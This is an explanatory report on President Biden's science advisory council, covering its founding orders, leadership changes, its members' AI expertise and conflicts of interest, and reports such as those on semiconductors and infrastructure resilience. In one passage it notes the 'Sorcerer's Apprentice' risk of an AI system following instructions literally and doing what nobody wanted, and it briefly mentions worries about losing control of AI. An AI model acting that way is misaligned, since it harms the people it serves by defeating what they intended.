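# President Biden's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and Its Work on AI, 2021 to 2025

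## What was Biden's science council, and who led it?

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, is a panel of scientists, engineers, executives and other experts, nearly all from outside the federal government, who advise the president on science and technology policy. Each president sets up a new council by executive order, a directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress, and picks its members. Joe Biden's council existed from January 2021 to January 2025. Its web page, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, traced such councils back to Franklin D. Roosevelt's Science Advisory Board of 1933. The page also described PCAST as the only group of outside advisors assigned to make science, technology and innovation recommendations to the president and the White House.

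### Executive Order 14007

Biden created the council by signing Executive Order 14007 on January 27, 2021, a week after taking office. The order is sometimes dated February 1, the day it was printed in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. It also revoked the October 2019 order that had established Donald Trump's first-term council.

The order, as the White House released it, allowed the council up to 26 members. One was the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, known in the order as the Science Advisor. That person usually also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates research policy across agencies, and a Science Advisor with both jobs could give a second seat to the US Chief Technology Officer. Biden appointed the rest, who had to come from outside the federal government. The Science Advisor was automatically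 a co-chair. Biden had to name one or two outside members as additional co-chairs, and he named two.

The council's members were to advise on policy affecting science, technology and innovation, and to supply technical information for policy in many other fields, including jobs and the economy, education, health, energy and the environment, homeland and national security, and racial equity. The order does not name AI, but AI fits easily under several of these fields. The council could take questions from the president, the Science Advisor, or the National Science and Technology Council, a body of senior officials that coordinates research across government.

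Biden also assigned PCAST two advisory roles established by Congress. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 calls for an advisory committee on federal computing research, and a 2003 law calls for an advisory panel on nanotechnology. PCAST was formally called the President's Innovation and Technology Advisory Committee when it performed the first role and the National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel when it performed the second.

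The closest the council came to having a power was its ability to request information from agencies. Agency heads had to give the co-chairs any scientific and technological information they requested that the council needed for its work, but only "to the extent permitted by law." The Science Advisor could also request security clearances for members so they could advise on classified matters. Members received travel expenses but no pay. The Department of Energy provided funding and staff support from its existing appropriations.

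The council could only advise. Its members could urge an agency to write a regulation or fund a program, but they could not regulate, award money or compel an agency to act. Biden's order included the usual clauses that left each agency's legal authority and the White House budget office's role unchanged, and that gave nobody a right to sue based on the order. A PCAST report therefore mattered only if someone with authority acted on it. The Science Advisor was best placed to make that happen, because he or she could commission advice from the council, co-chaired its meetings and worked alongside the people who might use the advice. The council called itself independent, which is fair in that its members kept their jobs in universities and companies, but the president chose them all and one of his aides helped run their meetings.

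Biden changed the council's terms three times. On September 13, 2021, he raised the maximum membership from 26 to 32 through Executive Order 14044, a one-sentence amendment (White House, 2021). He announced the members nine days later, and Charalambakis (2021), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, linked the increase to his wish for a broad range of perspectives. He also needed the higher limit because he had picked 30 people.

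His other two changes extended the council's expiry date. It would otherwise have lapsed after two years, in January 2023, but Biden renewed it through orders that each covered many advisory committees. Executive Order 14048, the White House's *Continuance or Reestablishment of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2021), extended PCAST and 32 other committees to September 30, 2023. Executive Order 14109, the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees and Amendments to Other Executive Orders* (2023), moved the date to September 30, 2025.

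Trump ended the council eight months before that date, on January 23, 2025. His Executive Order 14177, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), revoked Biden's order and set up a new council under the same name. It kept much of the wording, including the two statutory roles and the support from the Energy Department. But it lowered the maximum to 24 members and dropped energy, the environment, public health and racial equity from the list of subjects. It also gave both co-chair seats to officials, the Science Advisor and a Special Advisor for AI & Crypto.

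### What the public could see

PCAST worked under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside panels that advise the government. The Act requires public notice of meetings in the Federal Register. Biden had assigned most of his duties under the Act to the Secretary of Energy, so the Secretary's department issued the notices for this White House council. The Department of Energy (2021) published the notice of the first meeting on September 24, 2021, four days before the meeting began.

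Anyone could follow the public sessions online. Under the rules PCAST posted, members of the public could speak for two minutes each, with ten minutes in total for all speakers, or send in up to ten pages of written comments at any time. All comments and presentations became public documents, and meeting minutes were due about 45 days after each meeting. The council also debated and voted on its advice in public. For example, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Agenda* (2022) set aside half an hour on July 28, 2022, for members to discuss, and possibly vote on, a letter to the president about semiconductors, followed by ten minutes for public comment.

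The council could draft its reports in private. Biden's order let it form subcommittees and ad hoc groups to give it preliminary information, and federal rules under the Act exempt meetings in which members only gather facts or draft papers for the full committee. A small working group could thus spend months on a report before the full council discussed it in public. According to the minutes in PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), the co-chairs "called the public session to order" in November 2022, which suggests that the council also held private sessions.

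Briefings of the president were also closed to the public, as they had been under Barack Obama. A notice for March 2010, preserved in Benton's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, scheduled about an hour with Obama in the White House, closed to the public to accommodate his schedule and Secret Service protection. Biden met his council by video on January 20, 2022. The White House's *Readout of President Biden's Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2022) names the speakers and four subjects: the physical and financial risks of climate change, wildfires, public health, and American leadership in science and technology. It does not report what Biden asked or how he responded. An outsider can therefore learn what invited experts told the council and which reports came to a vote, but much less about who argued for what during the drafting or how Biden received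 the advice.

### The first co-chairs

Biden introduced his three co-chairs on January 16, 2021, before his inauguration. The White House biographies show three people from quite different fields:

- Eric Lander, the nominee for Science Advisor and OSTP director, was a geneticist who had helped to map the human genome. He was the founding director of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center of MIT and Harvard, and had already co-chaired PCAST under Obama.
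- Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the directed evolution of enzymes. She had co-founded three companies.
- Maria Zuber, a geophysicist and MIT's vice president for research, was the first woman to lead a NASA planetary mission. She had also chaired the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation.

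None of them was an AI specialist. That expertise sat among the ordinary members.

Biden was the first president to raise the Science Advisor's post to Cabinet level, and he set Lander's agenda in a letter with five questions. Lander read them out at the first meeting, on September 28, 2021, and the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021), record them. Biden asked what the pandemic could teach about public health, how science could help against climate change, and how the United States could lead the world in the technologies and industries of the future. He also asked how all Americans could share in the benefits and how to keep science itself healthy in the long run. None of the questions mentioned AI, though the third may have implied it. Lander compared the letter to the one Roosevelt sent in 1944 to his science advisor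 Vannevar Bush, whose reply shaped federal research policy for decades.

### Lander's resignation

Lander resigned just over four months after that meeting. Thomas (2022), in *Science adviser Eric Lander resigns over verbal abuse of staff*, reports that Rachel Wallace, a career civil servant whom Lander had demoted from OSTP's general counsel to deputy counsel, filed a complaint, and that the White House opened an investigation in the fall of 2021. In December the investigators concluded that the allegations were credible and that Lander had violated the White House's Safe and Respectful Workplace Policy. They reported that several women had complained to other staff that he spoke to them in a demeaning or abrasive way in front of colleagues. They did not find Wallace's demotion "procedurally improper," but found that he had punished her in other ways, such as excluding her from meetings.

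The White House's remedies were light. OSTP's roughly 140 staff had to take training on the policy, Lander had to meet with his subordinates more often, and officials would review his behavior again after 30 to 45 days. He still led OSTP and co-chaired the council when it briefed Biden on January 20.

On February 7, 2022, Politico published the story, based on a leaked recording of a briefing about the investigation and first-hand accounts from 14 current and former staff members. Eight of them thought the remedies were inadequate. Biden had told his appointees at the start of his term that he would fire "on the spot" anyone who treated a colleague with disrespect, and reporters now asked his press secretary why he had not fired Lander. Lander resigned that evening. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Biden science adviser Eric Lander resigns after violating workplace policy*, he wrote that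 the hurt he had caused was "my fault and my responsibility" and said he would leave by February 18.

The published findings were about OSTP, not PCAST. But the Science Advisor's job included co-chairing PCAST, so the council lost a leader too.

### Two people for one job

Later that month Biden split Lander's duties between two people. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and OSTP's deputy director for science and society, took over the office. Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist who had recently stepped down after 12 years as head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), became acting Science Advisor and acting co-chair of PCAST. The White House said it made both appointments because OSTP needed to be strong and because Biden wanted attention given to four projects: a new health research agency called ARPA-H, his cancer initiative, the search for a new NIH director, and PCAST.

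Neal Lane, who had held both jobs under Bill Clinton, told the journal Science that the split made no sense to him. He called it "an unprecedented experiment" that could weaken OSTP. Collins would not report to Nelson, yet both would work on ARPA-H and the cancer initiative, so Lane questioned who would be in charge and who would attend which meetings. He also feared that senior officials would treat Nelson as Collins's deputy, running the office while Collins took the public role.

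John Holdren, who had held both jobs under Obama, saw no problem with dividing them and expected two collegial people to work well together. He thought the arrangement filled a gap, because Biden wanted a prominent biomedical scientist to argue for his health plans in Congress and biomedicine was not Nelson's field. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefense researcher who had served several administrations, guessed in Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander* that Collins, just out of retirement, may not have wanted to manage another agency.

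Lane and Holdren disagreed less than it seems, because Lane was worried about long-term authority inside the government, while Holdren was judging a temporary arrangement. Both knew that the arrangement came with a loss of rank. Neither Collins nor Nelson got Lander's Cabinet seat or the title "assistant to the president." Holdren considered the title more important than the seat because it often brings access to the president. Biden's order defined the Science Advisor as the person with that exact title, so on a strict reading PCAST's official co-chair seat was vacant, and Collins performed its duties based on the president's announcement.

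### Arati Prabhakar

On June 21, 2022, Biden nominated Arati Prabhakar, an engineer and applied physicist, to take over both halves of the job. According to FCW's *President Biden nominates OSTP director* (2022), she led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, from 1993 to 1997. From 2012 to 2017 she directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military. Lander and Collins were geneticists, whereas Prabhakar's career had centered on semiconductors. In the early 1990s she was the first director of DARPA's microelectronics office.

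The Senate confirmed Prabhakar on September 22, 2022, by 56 votes to 40, though a footnote in PCAST's own minutes gives the date as September 23. Thomas (2022), in *Prabhakar Confirmed as OSTP Director*, lists ten Republicans who voted for her and one Democrat, Joe Manchin, who voted against. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the committee that handled her nomination, had objected to her written answers on "right to life issues," apparently abortion and fetal tissue research. He also raised her ties to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who was active in technology policy. Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had supported a nonprofit she founded in 2018. These ties were sensitive because Lander had clashed with OSTP's lawyers over, among other things, the use of personnel whom Schmidt indirectly funded. OSTP and Schmidt both defended that arrangement. Prabhakar agreed that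 it was important to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

She first appeared as co-chair at a public meeting on November 9, 2022, with the Cabinet rank and the title that Collins had lacked. She was still co-chair in October 2023, when Biden used Executive Order 14110 to ask the council for a report on AI in research.

### What the turnover interrupted

Three people served as the council's official co-chair within a year, but the changes barely affected its meeting schedule. PCAST's *2022 meetings* lists seven public meetings: one under Lander, five under Collins and one under Prabhakar. The council kept the March date it had set while Lander was in office, but met for one day instead of the planned two. Nine weeks passed between the last meeting under Lander and the first under Collins. The year's longest gap was eleven weeks, between May and July, well after Collins took over.

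Arnold and Zuber provided much of the continuity because they stayed on throughout and could keep projects moving. Arnold moderated a session on biomanufacturing in November 2021, and the resulting report came up for approval a year later, after the Science Advisor had changed twice. The council did almost all of its work on semiconductors during Collins's tenure. It heard from industry and university speakers in May 2022, had the letter to the president on its agenda in July, and considered the full report on September 7. Two weeks later, at his last public meeting, Collins announced that the council's first full report was out (PCAST, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2022).

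The council lost more time to its slow start in 2021 than to the resignation. Biden had named his co-chairs before he took office but did not announce the members until September 22, so almost eight months of the council's original two-year term passed before it could meet.

Anne-Marie Mazza was the council's executive director in March 2022, and Lara Campbell had replaced her by September. Collins brought his own interest in how the government communicates science. He introduced a session on the subject at his first public meeting, pointing out that more than 50 million Americans had yet to get a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

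It is harder to judge whether the council had less of the president's attention while its official co-chair lacked Cabinet rank, because the best evidence would come from the closed sessions. The council did stay in contact with the top of the administration. According to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2022), members spoke with Vice President Kamala Harris immediately before the March meeting, about six weeks after Lander resigned.

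## Which members knew AI, and from what side?

By September 2021, Biden had picked three co-chairs and 27 ordinary members for the council (Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber, 2021, *Biden Names President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*). Only one of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had built a career on AI research. Eight others knew fields relevant to AI, including chip design, computer security, mathematics, physics and economics.

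### The roster and its changes

Most members worked in fields far from computing. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) lists a former astronaut, a designer of wind turbines, a food scientist, a social psychologist and several climate scientists, along with two former Cabinet secretaries. Women made up half of PCAST for the first time. Twenty of the 30 members, including the co-chairs, belonged to the National Academies, the country's honorary societies for science, engineering and medicine (National Academies, 2021). Those 20 included seven of the nine members whose work was relevant to AI.

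By January 2023 the council was down to 28 members, again counting the co-chairs, and it was still that size in April 2024. Marvin Adams, a nuclear engineer, resigned in April 2022 after the Senate confirmed him for a post at the National Nuclear Security Administration, since members could not work for the federal government. Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, died that October, and Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, left in December. The only person to join was Dennis Assanis, a mechanical engineer who was then president of the University of Delaware. The changes of Science Advisor did not affect the total.

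*Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, a Nature report reprinted in Scientific American, gives a different count for Biden's council, with 28 members besides the chairs, 19 of them academic researchers. The total of 28 fits the 27 ordinary members of September 2021 plus Assanis, who together are everyone who ever served in that role.

Carter's departure was probably the council's biggest loss on AI. As deputy defense secretary in 2012, he had signed the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

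### Eric Horvitz

Horvitz is a physician and computer scientist. His early research was on how a machine should reason about uncertain evidence, such as a patient's symptoms, when it has limited time and computing power. He became Microsoft's chief scientific officer in 2020, after leading its research division.

He had also worked on AI's effects on society for more than a decade. As president of the main American association of AI researchers, he convened a panel on the field's long-term future in 2008 and 2009. Its members were mostly skeptical of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves beyond human control. In 2014 he started a study at Stanford that is meant to assess AI's effects every few years for a century. He helped set up Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, and he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which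 Congress created in 2018.

His views on the most serious risks are less clear. In January 2015 he told the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI. Later that year he and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich published an article on AI risks in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. One risk they raised was the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system follows its instructions literally and does something nobody wanted. In March 2023 he co-wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft paper arguing that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence.

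Two months later Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had not joined the call that spring for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told Fortune he would rather see research speed up. The two positions are compatible if one thinks the danger is real and more knowledge is the best protection against it.

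In October 2025 he and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers used AI design tools to rewrite toxins and other harmful proteins, keeping the parts that probably made them work. Much of the screening software missed many of the rewritten versions. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function.

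In June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Horvitz said publicly that opposing all regulation would hold the field back, and that guidance and rules could help speed it up. The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was among the companies lobbying for the ban. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study Horvitz had commissioned on ways to show where images and videos come from and whether someone has altered them.

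### Dally, Su and Venables

William Dally and Lisa Su knew the hardware that AI runs on. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time. Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia since 2009 and a former head of Stanford's computer science department, had helped invent this kind of parallel computing. He also worked on the models themselves, and in 2015 he, his student Song Han and two colleagues showed that they could remove about eight-ninths of the connections in a well-known image-recognition network without making it less accurate.

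Dally made his clearest public statement on AI risk on September 12, 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction and not reality." He argued that an AI model is a program limited by its training, its inputs and the outputs it can produce, so people will always decide how much power to give it. This argument leaves out the case that worries many safety researchers, in which people willingly give power to a system whose behavior they have misjudged. Dally also told the senators that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. This view was convenient for Nvidia, whose sales to China the government had begun to restrict a year earlier.

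In 2025 Dally shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with six others for work behind modern machine learning. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are among the best-known people warning about AI. On a panel with other winners that November, Dally said the aim was to build AI that helps people rather than replacing them.

Su is an electrical engineer who became known for helping to replace aluminum with copper in the wiring of chips. As chief executive of AMD, she ran Nvidia's main American rival in AI processors. She told a Senate committee in May 2025 that export controls had to let other countries adopt American technology, or they would turn to technology from elsewhere. That October, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with a very large number of processors, in a deal that could give OpenAI up to about a tenth of AMD's shares.

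Phil Venables came to AI through security. He was chief information security officer at Goldman Sachs and later at Google Cloud. In June 2023 he and a colleague introduced Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of practices for protecting AI systems against threats such as model theft or the poisoning of training data. Securing a model against intruders is different from making sure it behaves well, though both matter more as AI systems become more capable.

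### Tao, Greene and the other academics

Council members Terence Tao and Laura Greene led the working group on generative AI, though neither was an AI developer by training. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, studies superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance.

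Tao has become one of the most closely watched commentators on AI in mathematics. In June 2023 he wrote an essay for a collection organized by Horvitz, whose contributors had been able to try GPT-4 before its release. He predicted that the AI of 2026, used properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research." He was less impressed by OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, when he compared working with it to advising a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student.

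He guards against fluent mistakes by having a computer check the proof. In late 2023 he led a project to translate a new proof he had written with three colleagues into Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. He then organized a larger experiment with volunteers, many of whom had never met. They settled about 22 million questions of the form "does this algebraic law imply that one?" Older automated provers did much more of that work than language models.

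By November 2025 Tao was working with Google DeepMind researchers on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to find better solutions. They tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known results on most and improved on several. In January 2026 he reported that AI tools had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős more or less autonomously. He cautioned that many such problems had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them.

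Greene has said much less in public about AI. Before joining the council she was president of the American Physical Society, and she was chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which serves researchers from many institutions. That experience is useful for judging what scientists would need in order to use AI, such as shared equipment and well-kept data, but it gave her no special knowledge of how AI models work or fail.

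Three other academics were in a similar position:

- Saul Perlmutter, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the universe's expansion is accelerating, directed a data science institute at Berkeley and taught courses on critical thinking. In a 2025 interview he warned that AI can give students the impression that they have learned the basics before they really have.
- William Press, an astrophysicist turned computer scientist and computational biologist, co-wrote *Numerical Recipes*, a standard guide to scientific computing. He had been vice-chair of Obama's council.
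- Jonathan Levin, an economist, studied competition and internet markets, which is relevant to a technology that few companies can afford to build. He became president of Stanford in August 2024.

### Conflicts of interest

Horvitz, Dally, Su and Venables all worked for companies that sell AI, the chips for it or computing time to run it. Almost any advice on AI could affect those companies. For example, the council supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and models for researchers. Such a pool needs chips and cloud services, and all four companies were obvious candidates to supply them.

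Under federal ethics rules, outside experts who join an advisory panel to give their own judgment normally count as special government employees, even if they are unpaid. They commit a crime if they take part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or their employer's. But broad policy that affects a large and diverse group of people is not a particular matter, so members of a council like PCAST are free to advise on it. They may also advise on a matter that affects a whole industry, as long as it has no special effect on their employer.

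This second exception does not cover a member's stock in the employer, which is a significant limit for a chief executive. But an official can waive the ban after certifying that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Under these rules, Dally could probably recommend more computing for scientists in general, but he could not recommend that an agency buy a particular Nvidia machine.

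The Federal Advisory Committee Act also requires panels to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. Outsiders can judge that balance from a list of names, but they cannot easily judge financial conflicts because panel members usually file their disclosures confidentially.

The best-known criticism of industry's role in AI advice targeted bodies other than PCAST. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued the national security commission on which Horvitz served, and in 2020 a judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings and records to the public. In her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, argued that a few companies control the computing and data that academic AI research depends on, and so can shape which questions researchers ask. That October two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society,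 objected to the NAIRR on related grounds, fearing that a public resource built on rented commercial infrastructure would entrench the same companies. This objection also applies to PCAST's advice, even if every member followed the ethics rules.

There is still a good case for including company employees on the council, because many of the people who understood the leading AI systems worked in industry, as did the people who designed the chips. Tao got an early look at GPT-4 through Horvitz, which gave him firsthand experience of the technology before the council took up generative AI. It also meant that Microsoft had introduced an influential scientist to a product in which it had invested billions.

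Members who worked for big companies did not share a single view either. Horvitz signed the extinction statement less than four months before Dally dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction, and in 2025 Horvitz opposed a policy that his own employer was reportedly lobbying for. Still, members' willingness to disagree with their companies is a weak safeguard, since nobody can require it. Industry members were a minority on the council, which was a stronger safeguard. The academics could outvote them, and two academics ran the AI working group.

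### The missing expertise

No member specialized in alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Horvitz came closest, through his writing on systems that misread their instructions. None of the members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none was known mainly for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The council also had little expertise in discrimination by algorithms. Jennifer Richeson, a Yale psychologist, was an expert on racial bias in people rather than in algorithms.

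The timing explains much of this, because Biden picked the members 14 months before ChatGPT came out, when the questions he had set were mainly about the pandemic, the climate and economic competition. He could have added members after that, since the council had 28 people and a limit of 32, but he did not add an AI safety researcher. The council could invite outside experts to speak, which filled some of the gap, but guests do not draft the report or vote on it.

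### The 2026 council

Donald Trump's second-term council leaned much further toward industry. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* named 13 people on March 25, 2026, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. By Scientific American's count, at least nine were billionaires and only one, the quantum physicist John Martinis, was a university researcher. Su was the only one who had also served under Biden. Greene praised her and Martinis as outstanding in both science and technology, and Brin, Huang and Su all belonged to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). But earlier councils had usually drawn their company members from research heads and chief technology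 officers, whereas most of these were current or former chief executives, who had much more to gain or lose from the advice. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that Trump could add up to 11 people, but the number looks closer to nine because the two co-chairs count toward the limit of 24. The White House promised more appointments soon, but news reports that November still named only people from the original 13. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House task force agreed in October to commission a report from the council on AI risks, including biosecurity and the control of models. The council was due to hold its first meeting on November 6, but *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the administration canceled it and that the Energy Department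 briefly listed a new date before retracting it.

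## What did the council work on besides AI?

Most of the council's published advice was about health, climate, industry and the state of American science. Biden had chosen these priorities before he took office. In *A Letter to Dr. Eric S. Lander*, dated January 15, Biden (2021) asked for "general strategies, specific actions, and new structures" in reply to the five questions that Lander later read to the council.

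Biden added more specific requests under each question. On health, he wanted faster responses to new pathogens and faster clinical trials. On climate, he asked how federal research money and purchasing could build up clean industries, as they once had for semiconductors. He framed the third question, about leading in new technologies, as a competition with China. Here he did mention AI, as one example alongside synthetic biology. He asked how much the country should invest and how to make sure new technology created good jobs. The last two questions covered topics ranging from regional science hubs to making the government an attractive place for scientists to work.

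### How a topic became a report

Council members could propose topics and volunteer to lead the work. The Science Advisor had to approve each topic in consultation with the president, his chief of staff and other senior aides, according to *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a study of these councils by Rice University researchers. The president could also request a report, as Biden did on AI in research.

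A working group of roughly ten people, led by one or more council members and often including outsiders, then took over. A small staff, with help from policy fellows and contractors, did background research and some of the writing. Some earlier councils showed draft recommendations to senior officials before publication. That can make advice easier to carry out, but it also gives officials a chance to soften it.

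The report on wildland firefighting is one example. Biden had made clear to the council how much he cared about firefighters, according to Zuber. John Dabiri, an engineer at Caltech, and Kathryn Sullivan, the former astronaut, led the working group. The slides for PCAST's *Modernizing Wildland Firefighting To Protect our Firefighters* (2023) list four other council members, including Ashton Carter, who died before the group finished.

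The group consulted Forest Service leaders, the US Fire Administrator, a former head of firefighting in California and people at the National Interagency Fire Center. Engine company commanders told the group that almost nobody was paying attention to new technology and that crews had no budget or expertise to adopt it.

On January 19, 2023, Dabiri and Sullivan presented five recommendations on wildfires at a public meeting. The most ambitious was to create a joint office of several agencies, with authority delegated by Cabinet secretaries, to choose new equipment and get it into use. They also wanted the Pentagon to consider opening up more satellite data to researchers, who could use it to study the more than 1.5 million American wildfires since 2000 and build better models of how fires spread.

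According to PCAST's minutes, other members questioned them about the details. Andrea Goldsmith, an electrical engineer, wanted the recommendation on "commercial" technology to cover military and police equipment too, and Dabiri agreed to change the wording. Horvitz asked whether the federal government should have more say over where new housing goes. Sullivan thought that would be a lot to ask, because cities and counties control zoning. When Lisa Cooper, a health equity researcher, asked about money, Sullivan replied that the Forest Service set aside $2 million to $4 million a year for this kind of work but moved it to firefighting in bad seasons.

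The council then approved the report unanimously. The meeting took 55 minutes, and no member of the public asked to speak. The members had probably settled any serious disagreements beforehand, in the working group or in private sessions. The council released the report on February 22 (PCAST, 2023) and sent it to Biden with a letter summarizing its advice.

### The full list

PCAST's *Documents & Reports*, an archived White House page, lists 19 items: 14 reports, four letters and one joint statement. The titles below are shortened.

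| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| August 9, 2022 | Semiconductor research and development (letter) |
| September 20, 2022 | Semiconductor research and development |
| December 8, 2022 | Strengthening US biomanufacturing |
| February 22, 2023 | Modernizing wildland firefighting |
| April 24, 2023 | Extreme weather risk |
| May 1, 2023 | The public health workforce |
| August 18, 2023 | The National Nanotechnology Initiative |
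| August 29, 2023 | Public engagement with the sciences (letter) |
| September 7, 2023 | Patient safety |
| February 20, 2024 | Reducing greenhouse gas emissions |
| February 27, 2024 | Cyber-physical resilience |
| March 14, 2024 | Joint statement with the UK's Council for Science and Technology |
| April 29, 2024 | AI in research |
| September 20, 2024 | Nutrition science |
| October 23, 2024 | Science and technology talent in the federal workforce (letter) |
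| December 5, 2024 | Federal networking and computing research |
| December 14, 2024 | Groundwater security |
| January 15, 2025 | The value of the social sciences |
| January 15, 2025 | Future opportunities for science and technology (letter) |

Obama's council produced 36 reports and letters in eight years, so Biden's published at about the same rate, even though it released nothing in its first 18 months. Most of the subjects fit Biden's questions. The biggest gap is pandemics, which he had put first. The council's report on the public health workforce came closest to covering them.

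In its last letter, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025), PCAST criticized Congress for not funding research at the level Biden had requested and suggested future work on topics including aging, loneliness and nuclear energy. Zhang reported in *Biden's PCAST Offers Parting Ideas on S&T Opportunities* (2025) that members also discussed large national projects at their final meeting. Goldsmith gave reversing climate change as a possible example.

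### Semiconductors

According to the figures the council used, American companies earned 47% of the world's semiconductor revenue, but factories in the United States made only 12% of chips, down from 37% in 1990. Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced chips. On August 9, 2022, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing and $11 billion over five years for research. The council sent him its letter the same day, and the full report followed six weeks later. By then Congress had set the amounts, so the council could only influence how the Commerce Department spent the research money.

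The council's main concern in PCAST's *Revitalizing the U.S. Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2022) was the cost of trying out new ideas. Designing an advanced chip could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and prototyping and manufacturing it could cost billions. Few universities or young companies could afford that, and semiconductor startups had attracted less than 1% of American venture capital each year since 2013. The Act funded a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and researchers would share equipment. Most of the council's ten recommendations were about how to set it up and what it should pay for:

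- The Commerce Department should establish the center as an independent public-private partnership by the end of 2023, with up to six groups around the country specializing in areas such as memory or packaging.
- The center should spend 30% to 50% of its annual funding directly on research.
- It should create a fund of about $500 million for startups by the end of 2023.
- By the end of 2025 it should offer a "chiplet" platform, a set of standard, working parts to which a startup could attach its own small chip. The council expected this to cut the money a startup needs by about 90% and the time to market by at least half.
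- The government should spend about $1 billion over five years on teaching laboratories, courses and new faculty, with the aim of producing 10,000 more graduates a year. The center's research money should also support about 2,500 students a year.

The council also wanted faster processing of some immigration petitions from chip experts. One of its proposed "grand challenges" was to reach zettascale computing, or a billion trillion calculations a second. The research agenda included energy-efficient computing and specialized processors, which both matter for AI.

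Dally and Su led the working group, and Goldsmith was the only other council member in it. Six of its 11 members worked for companies that design or make chips: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, IBM, Micron and Texas Instruments. Industry therefore had a majority in the group but not on the full council. Four of the five guests who spoke to the council about semiconductors in May 2022 also came from industry, including Intel's chief executive, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2022).

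The companies in the working group stood to gain from the center. For example, the group recommended that members of each regional coalition receive royalty-free licenses to the inventions it funded. The licenses would help startups and universities, but also the established companies that joined.

In its farewell letter, the council told Biden that the government had implemented its advice on semiconductors and biomanufacturing through "prototyping hubs, defined goals, and expanded coalitions." This was the council's own assessment, and the council did not specify which recommendations it meant. It also cannot take credit for the center itself, which the Act had already funded.

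### Keeping power and water running

A cyber-physical system is a physical system that depends on computers, such as a power grid, a pipeline or a water treatment plant. It is resilient if it can keep working, perhaps less well, when part of it fails or is attacked. If a water plant loses its sensors, for instance, the staff should be able to switch to backups or manual controls and still deliver clean water.

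When Horvitz and Venables started a working group on cyber-physical resilience in March 2023, PCAST (2023) invited the public to email ideas. The group's report, PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), came out the following February. The group argued that no defense can keep out every attacker, so operators must also limit the damage. One of its examples was the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. Criminals hit the company's billing systems with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The pipeline itself still worked, but the operators did not fully understand how everything was connected, and they shut down 5,500 miles of it for four days.

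The group also warned against simply strengthening whichever part failed last. People then trust that part more and make other systems depend on it, which can make the next failure worse.

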